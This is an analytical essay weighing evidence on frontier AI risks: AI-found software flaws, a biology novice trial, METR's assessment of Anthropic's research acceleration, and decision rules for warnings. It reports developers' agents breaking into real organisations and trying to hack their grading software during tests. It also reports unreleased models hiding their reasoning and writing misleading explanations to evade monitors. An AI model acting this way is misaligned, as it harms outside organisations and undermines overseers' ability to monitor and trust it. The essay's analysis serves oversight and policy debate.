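The number of published flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks. Most of these flaws came to light because defenders were looking for them, and installing a fix stops attackers from using the flaw. The danger comes between the announcement of a fix and its installation. Mythos Preview could turn publicly known Linux flaws into a working exploit in under a day, while many organisations take weeks to update their machines. Epoch AI expected that if models like this became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

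### After similar models reached the public

By May, anyone could use GPT-5.5, and sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe had followed. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had withheld, so the lack of a catastrophe is only limited evidence about that version.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Neither release appears to have led to anything like Friedman's picture of criminals hacking every major system. This doesn't show that the models could not have caused serious harm, because both companies had added safeguards against misuse and OpenAI had limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Defenders had also had several months to fix flaws. The models may never have been very dangerous, the precautions may have worked, or attackers may have needed more time.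 An open model as good at exploits as Mythos Preview would be a much better test, because anyone could run it without safeguards.

The clearest change so far has been in software maintainers' workload. In late May, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day on average. About a year earlier, many reports had been AI-generated nonsense. From about March 2026, they were mostly detailed and accurate, which made them harder to dismiss. Stenberg was working so much that his wife raised concerns about his health.

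In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest. Stenberg knew of no attack that had resulted, although he admitted it was too early to be sure. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI in some way.

The overload has already weakened curl's defences slightly. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg conceded that they would have a little longer to exploit each flaw before users received the fix. He also noticed that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers immediately use AI, as attackers also could, to search for related mistakes that the maintainers missed.

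So the condition that defenders fall behind is partly met for curl, but the consequences have been mild because nearly all the flaws are minor. A project with more serious flaws and fewer maintainers could be in much greater trouble. Stenberg expected that any program whose developers had never scanned it with AI would have a great many flaws.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A hacking test can come close to the real task, because an exploit that works on a tester's computer will often work on someone else's. In biology, by contrast, a model can answer questions about laboratory work, but a person still has to do that work by hand, and many of the skills are hard to put into words.

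Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this matters. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease.

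The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who graded the samples did not know which group each came from.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as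 likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The result rules out the large benefit the designers expected, but not a smaller one that would still matter if many people tried.

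The trial gives more direct evidence against inferring danger from test scores alone. By 2025, leading models already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet novices who used them did not finish the work more often than novices without them. Hong and colleagues suggested that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

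The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. But the trial made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain the materials and equipment and join all the steps together. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

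In Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview, biology PhDs failed to produce a catastrophic plan free of critical flaws. These trials involved a much newer model and more skilled people. They tested planning, not lab work, so they do not show whether a novice with the same model could carry out a simpler plan. They are mainly relevant to CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two biological thresholds, while the randomised trial is more relevant to CB-1, which concerns people with basic training.

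Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The best public evidence about novices is therefore more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues noted that specialised biology systems had already reduced the kinds of error that held their participants back. The trial therefore can't prove that today's models are harmless, any more than a benchmark can prove that they are dangerous.

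### When developers' own agents reach real systems

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured. These incidents bear on AISI's caveat about simulated networks, because the agents succeeded against real systems that their testers had not designed to be broken into. The incidents do not establish that the agents could defeat every well-defended target, and the damage was small.

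The incidents are better evidence of the agents' capabilities than of their goals. A goal of scoring well on the test explains the OpenAI agents' attempt to hack their grading software at least as well as a goal of doing damage does. The difference matters little to the company under attack, but it matters to a developer deciding what to fix. Training a model to respect the limits of its task addresses its behaviour but leaves it just as able to break into computer systems if someone directs it to.

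Harm also depends on containment. The same agents, with the same abilities and habits, would have harmed nobody outside if the barriers around the tests had held. A developer can therefore reduce this danger without weakening the model, for example by checking that a test network has no route to the internet. But as models get better at finding flaws, including flaws in the barriers, a setup that was safe for last year's model may not be safe for a newer one.

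Kapoor and colleagues' method does not cover this kind of harm, since they limited it to deliberate misuse and excluded scenarios in which AI systems seize control. Their idea of a baseline is still useful. Before models could run an attack by themselves, the risk that a developer's test would cause a break-in at another company was close to zero, so nearly all of the current risk is marginal risk. Because this can happen without a criminal obtaining the model, keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic did in April, does not protect against an accident inside the company that built it.

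## Whether AI-driven research has crossed Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic had no threshold for hacking when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, so people could not settle the argument about that model by checking it against one. Anthropic does have a numerical threshold for the speed of AI research. METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and reported in November 2026 on how close it was to that threshold, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

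Anthropic calls its threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July sets two conditions for crossing it, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

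In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez explained why people fear faster research, even though it harms nobody by itself. If a model does much of the coding and experimenting, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work. Each round leaves developers less time to check that a model is safe before they use it to build its successor. METR also warned that extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly.

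Suppose a company takes six months to test a model and build safeguards for it. If research has doubled in speed, the company's newest model will by then be ahead by what used to be a year of progress. Hospitals and software maintainers would also have half as long to prepare for each new level of hacking ability.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. If it has already crossed the threshold, those measures are due now.

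### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, as Brinsa pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

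Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They were very uncertain, and thought the true speedup could easily be closer to 1.3x or 3x.

Their main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The later scores included those of three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

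The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. In April, such an estimate depended heavily on one model, Mythos Preview. From the public models alone, one can still argue that Anthropic made one large step with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz, writing on 9 November, thought this argument failed once the unreleased models were included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also uses them to explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

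The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reported that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the company has sped up less than its own index suggests. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be too low. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

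METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power is growing, but it was already growing before October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it was much less sure of this. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez summarized the reasoning by saying that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

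Anthropic's researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

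### Whether 1.9 counts as two

On a strict reading of the threshold, only the speed that AI adds should count. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the calculation is

speed due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72,

and the same step turns METR's interval into a range from 1.4 to 2.4. To reach two in this way, Anthropic's total speed would have to be 2.25 times the old rate.

This calculation assumes that AI and the other causes each add a fixed amount to the old rate. METR gave its 80% as a share of the acceleration, meaning the increase over the old rate, so it applies to the increase of 0.9 rather than the whole 1.9. But the causes may multiply each other's effects instead of adding up, for example if a larger staff gets more out of AI. AI's part would then be 1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67, with a range from 1.4 to 2.3. Both methods put AI's contribution at about 1.7, so the choice between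 them hardly matters here.

Whether to make the subtraction at all matters more. Cotra's summary of the policy requires that the total rate double and that AI be a plausible reason for it. It does not require AI to account for the whole doubling. On this reading, the relevant figure is 1.9, and METR's estimate of AI's share easily meets the second condition.

Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution, with half of the probability on each side of 1.9, gives about a 40% chance that the total rate has at least doubled and about a 20% chance that it has reached 2.25, as the strict reading requires. These estimates leave out the uncertainty in METR's assumptions and in the 80% figure, so they mainly show how much the answer depends on the threshold's wording.

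The baseline is also debatable. METR compared recent progress with the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained period had been 20% quicker than METR's average, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2025. If it had sped up their work by 10% during METR's baseline period, the 1.9 figure would rise to about 2.1 when measured against research without AI.

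The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers only tasks with results that someone can specify and grade. Much of a researcher's work is deciding which experiment to try next, and benchmarks measure that poorly. METR thought it might therefore be overstating the acceleration. But it also saw evidence that practical effects had sometimes grown faster than the index suggested.

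Finally, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it expects a doubling, even if it has not yet observed one. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. That makes it easier to expect a doubling, but METR had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in its conclusion.

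### How much faster the staff feel

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks suggest. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

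Even if the answers were accurate, they would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k).

With k = 12 and f = 0.5, the result is about 1.85, so a twelvefold gain on half of the work would not quite double the pace of research if researchers spent the other half waiting for training runs.

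Earlier surveys had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In METR's own survey on AI use, published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the same people estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

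Counting code avoids the bias in self-reports, but it can overstate productivity gains. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used this figure in July to estimate the gain in productivity, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed, and Anthropic conceded that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

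Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quoted, extended the trend and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

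This index measures a share of the work, so no value corresponds to a doubling of speed. A company could give AI a quarter of its tasks and gain little speed if people still did the slowest steps. It could also more than double its speed while people led most of the work, if AI helped them enough. The index's rapid rise is evidence that AI's role is growing, which supports METR's judgement about the cause of the acceleration more than its estimate of the size.

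### Anthropic's changing answers

METR had also objected that, in the February Risk Report, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

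METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. When METR worked through the private figures, one leading indicator gave a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

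In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is severe. METR also concluded that the public Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

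No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic could truthfully report a central estimate below the threshold, but readers of the public version could not tell how close it was or how little confidence the company had in the difference. Publishing the estimate with its range would have shown them both.

Anthropic next addressed the threshold in early November in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is a stronger warning than August's, but it implies that Anthropic had not declared the threshold met. Companies have legal reasons to disclose serious risks in an S-1, so the phrase is better evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously than of any particular rate of progress.

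Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, responded to METR on the day it published. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He did not say whether the company had crossed its threshold, but he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

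### How others read the evidence

Cotra concluded on 6 November, the day after METR's report, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion fits the policy's wording fairly well, because the policy requires only a plausible link to AI and counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects. But it depends on treating 1.9 as close enough to two, and gains on gradable tasks as overall progress. The public evidence better supports the more cautious conclusion that Anthropic cannot rule out having crossed the threshold. Developers have usually treated that degree of uncertainty as enough for a precautionary declaration about weapons or hacking.

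According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Redwood's blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was sceptical of staff estimates of a fourfold productivity gain. It took the claim to mean that AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in one hour, including meetings and thinking. The post called this very unlikely, but said a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

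The top of Greenblatt's range is the bottom of what METR considered likely, so his estimate was probably too low, though METR's report does not prove it. The report weakens the post's doubts about a fourfold gain in labour less, since Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast without its employees being four times as productive. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for discussion and for help with the modelling in her post, but that does not show he agreed with her about the threshold.

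In September, Ramez Naam doubted that AI research was taking off. He argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks were flat, but they had improved by October. He also wrote before METR's report and about OpenAI rather than Anthropic, so he was not responding to METR's findings. His complaint that benchmarks exaggerate progress in real research still applies to METR's main published estimate, which comes from benchmarks. If he is right, Anthropic may have doubled its rate of improvement on benchmarks without doubling it overall.

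Some people who accepted METR's estimate disagreed about what it implied. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. On 12 November, Tom Davidson (2026) was more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. METR's report strongly persuaded him that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately persuaded him that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

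Davidson divided the feedback loop into three stages. Better models do more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop accelerates if each round of improvement is larger than the last, for example by 20%. If each round is instead 20% smaller, the total improvement can never exceed five times the first gain.

He thought recent progress was good evidence for the first stage, because moderately better models could do far more research. He was less sure about the second. Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed without running out of computing power for experiments, which counts against the strongest claims that compute limits research. But a shortage could still appear later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. Crossing Anthropic's threshold would therefore show that AI had sped up research a great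 deal, but not that the process could continue without ever more computing power.

### What the redactions prevent outsiders from checking

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

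The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without these, outsiders can't check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which matters for the threshold's second condition. They also can't check METR's impression that nothing will slow progress soon, which affects whether Anthropic should expect a doubling.

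Outsiders can check the benchmark result a little better, by comparing it with Epoch AI's public index, where Claude Fable 5.2's record score is consistent with some acceleration. But the index leaves out unreleased models, which raised METR's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. That is a serious argument for withholding training methods. It is weaker for summary figures, such as a range for AI's share of the speed-up at each stage of training, which would reveal much less about how Anthropic achieved the speed-up. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress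 subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the full version.

Anthropic also declined to give METR some information that it considered too sensitive. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

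Publishing all the evidence would not end the disagreement, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Not everyone on METR's team agreed that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

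## How to decide when the evidence is mixed

Even if everyone at METR had agreed on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, they could still have disagreed about what the company should do, because they might differ on how much delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk of missing a threshold.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Weather forecasters use a simple rule, the cost-loss model, to separate the probability of a danger from the stakes. Suppose that a precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real, and that it averts a loss of L if the danger is real. If the danger has probability p, the precaution averts an expected loss of p × L, so it is worth taking when

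p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

A town that can spend £10,000 gritting its roads to avert £100,000 of accidents should do so whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. It will grit on many nights when no ice forms, but those nights do not show that the policy was wrong.

The same rule works for warnings about AI models. The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that 5% of major releases cross a dangerous threshold, and that observers raise the alarm about 90% of those and 20% of the rest. In 1,000 releases, the results would be:

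| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threshold | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No threshold | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Of the 235 warnings, 45 are right, so a warning raises the probability of a real threshold from 5% to about 19%. If L is twenty times C, a precaution is worth taking when that probability is above 5%. A developer should therefore act on every warning, although about four in five are false. Without a warning, the probability is below 1%, so the developer should go ahead.

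Taking the precaution for all 1,000 releases would cost 1,000C. Never taking it would also cost 1,000C, because the developer would suffer 50 losses of 20C each. Acting only on the warnings would cost 335C, with 235C for the precautions and 100C for the five missed thresholds. That is about two-thirds less than either alternative, even though most of the warnings would be false.

Someone who accepts these probabilities but thinks L is only four times C would need a probability of 25% to act, and so should ignore the warning. The starting probability also affects the decision. If only 1% of releases crossed a threshold, a warning would raise the probability to about 4%, just below the 5% needed to act when L is twenty times C. The record of earlier alarms is too short to show which starting probability is closer to the truth.

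A developer can also choose between stronger and weaker precautions. Suppose that delaying a release would cost $1 billion and avert $40 billion of harm if the danger is real. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2.5%. If also halting training would cost another $20 billion and avert another $50 billion of harm, it is worthwhile only above 40%. At 19%, the developer should delay the release and continue training. People who support delaying a release but oppose halting training may therefore be as worried as those who support both.

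### Disputes over the loss and the cost

L is the hardest number to agree on. Amodei imagined a botnet causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while others fear human extinction. If L is extinction, C / L is close to zero, and the rule seems to justify almost any precaution on the faintest suspicion. One answer is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to rely on them. Another is that drastic precautions may carry catastrophic risks of their own, in which case L should include only the net reduction in risk. Amodei believes a pause would carry such a risk if authoritarian states built powerful AI first.

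Withholding a model also hurts defenders, who could have used it to fix their software. They lose the most when the model really is powerful, so the precaution has less benefit in the case that justifies it. In the example, if lost defensive work cancelled half of L, the threshold for acting would rise from 5% to 10%. Anthropic tried to reduce this loss in April by giving Mythos Preview to defenders first.

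Hurrying to repair software can also cause disruption. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* another rise in incidents that organisations insisted were not cyberattacks. Some organisations said rushed patching had crashed their systems. Mowshowitz was plainly sceptical of these assurances, but if they are true, the precautions caused some of the disruption.

A company acting alone also achieves less than an industry acting together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief in the industry that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow progress. Suppose that rivals would soon release a similar model anyway, so that one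 company's restraint averts only a quarter of the loss. In the example, the probability needed to justify slowing down would then be 20%, just above the 19% that a warning provides. The company could therefore reasonably refuse to slow down alone while supporting a rule that slowed everyone.

A company also bears most of C, while people outside it would bear most of L. An executive who considers only the company's losses will therefore demand stronger evidence of danger than the public would, even if the executive is honest about the model. This is a reason to let regulators make some of these decisions.

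The rule also treats the decision as final, although a developer can often reverse it later. A developer can lift a restriction once better tests are available, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. If an outside tester will report in a few weeks, a short delay may be worthwhile even if the developer expects a reassuring result.

### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

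If people stop listening after several false alarms, each false alarm does harm that the simple rule leaves out. American tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence, because about three in four have been false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. After adjusting for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

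Other studies have found a weaker effect or none. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed residents of the South Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 that both led to evacuation orders but struck further north. The first false alarm had little effect on how residents responded to the second order. People may be more forgiving of a near miss because they can see that the danger was real.

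In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Those who received advice with many false alarms trusted it less and made worse decisions. Making the advice slightly less cautious helped little, but telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

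The cost of lost trust can be added to the rule. If each false alarm does damage F to later warnings, a precaution is worth taking when

p > (C + F) / (L + F).

If L is 20C and F is 2C, the probability needed to justify acting rises from 5% to about 14%, so acting on the warning is still justified. If F is 4C, it rises to about 21%, and acting is no longer justified. Nobody has measured F for AI, and people may react differently to a company's warning about its own product than to a weather service's warning.

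A developer can limit the damage by publishing a probability, or at least by making clear that it has failed to rule out a danger rather than found one. It can also take precautions without much publicity. Some people who thought Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview still thought it should have left the public claims to AISI and other independent testers. They worried that warnings that look like marketing make the public less willing to believe later ones. But a quiet restriction would not have warned the many organisations that needed to patch their systems.

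### Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

In the example, observers raise the alarm 4.5 times as often when the danger is real (90%) as when it is not (20%). This ratio determines how much a warning should change anyone's mind:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not).

The odds rise from 1:19 to 4.5:19, which is a probability of 19%, as before. If a company would issue a warning whether or not its model was dangerous, the ratio would be one and outsiders would learn nothing from the warning. They would also learn nothing from a company that would reassure them either way. It therefore helps to ask what a speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

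AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate danger and to play it down. Fortune (2026) reported that sceptics see the industry's warnings partly as a way to make its products seem all-powerful. But alarming news can bring regulation and lawsuits and frighten investors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. Five days later, its shares fell below their offer price in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Axios reported on employees' fears about unreleased models the same day. The timing does not prove that the article caused the fall, but Anthropic now has shareholders who would rather hear good news.

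OpenAI may hesitate to publish anything that a court could treat as an admission, because California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

People outside the AI companies can have financial interests too. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia for decades, called the fears a distraction and said that the laboratories would have to shut if their models proved unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Nvidia earns more when developers train more models, so his reassurance is weak evidence, though it could be correct.

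Some statements have few consequences for the speaker, whether or not the speaker believes them. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, but given the disclosure rules, the listing is weak evidence of how likely the company considers them. If a company gives up revenue by delaying a product, that is better evidence that it is worried, unless it had another reason for the delay, such as a shortage of computing power.

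### What employees said about unreleased models

Employees can see models and test results that outsiders cannot, but confidentiality often keeps them from showing their evidence. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that the warning was a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

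Coxon gave up his job and, according to Mowshowitz, later pledged to donate his equity, so his warning is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the company's value. These actions are good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, because a sincere person can still misjudge a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported broader concern in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had apparently hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

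Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep the most capable models for internal use and sell only products built on them. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

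Two dozen sources are much better than one only if they know different things. In the example, two independent warnings would raise the probability from 5% to about 52%. If the second person had only heard about the danger from the first, the probability would stay at 19%, where the first warning left it. Axios did not name the employees, so readers cannot tell how many had tested the models themselves. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter, and the two companies employ thousands of people.

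Public events support parts of the account. Mills noted that unreleased models had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face and had produced proofs of hundreds of mathematical results. The proofs are evidence of the models' ability, and the attack is evidence that the companies had failed to contain them at least once. OpenAI had also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests. This doesn't establish that the newest models are impossible to control, but it makes the employees' claims credible enough to justify an outside investigation, which would be far less disruptive than halting development.

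### What outside evaluators were promised and given

Outside evaluators with access to the models would not have to rely on what employees or executives say about them. In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators would examine evidence the company keeps confidential and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. This arrangement is separate from METR's assessment of research speed. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for that assessment.

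According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

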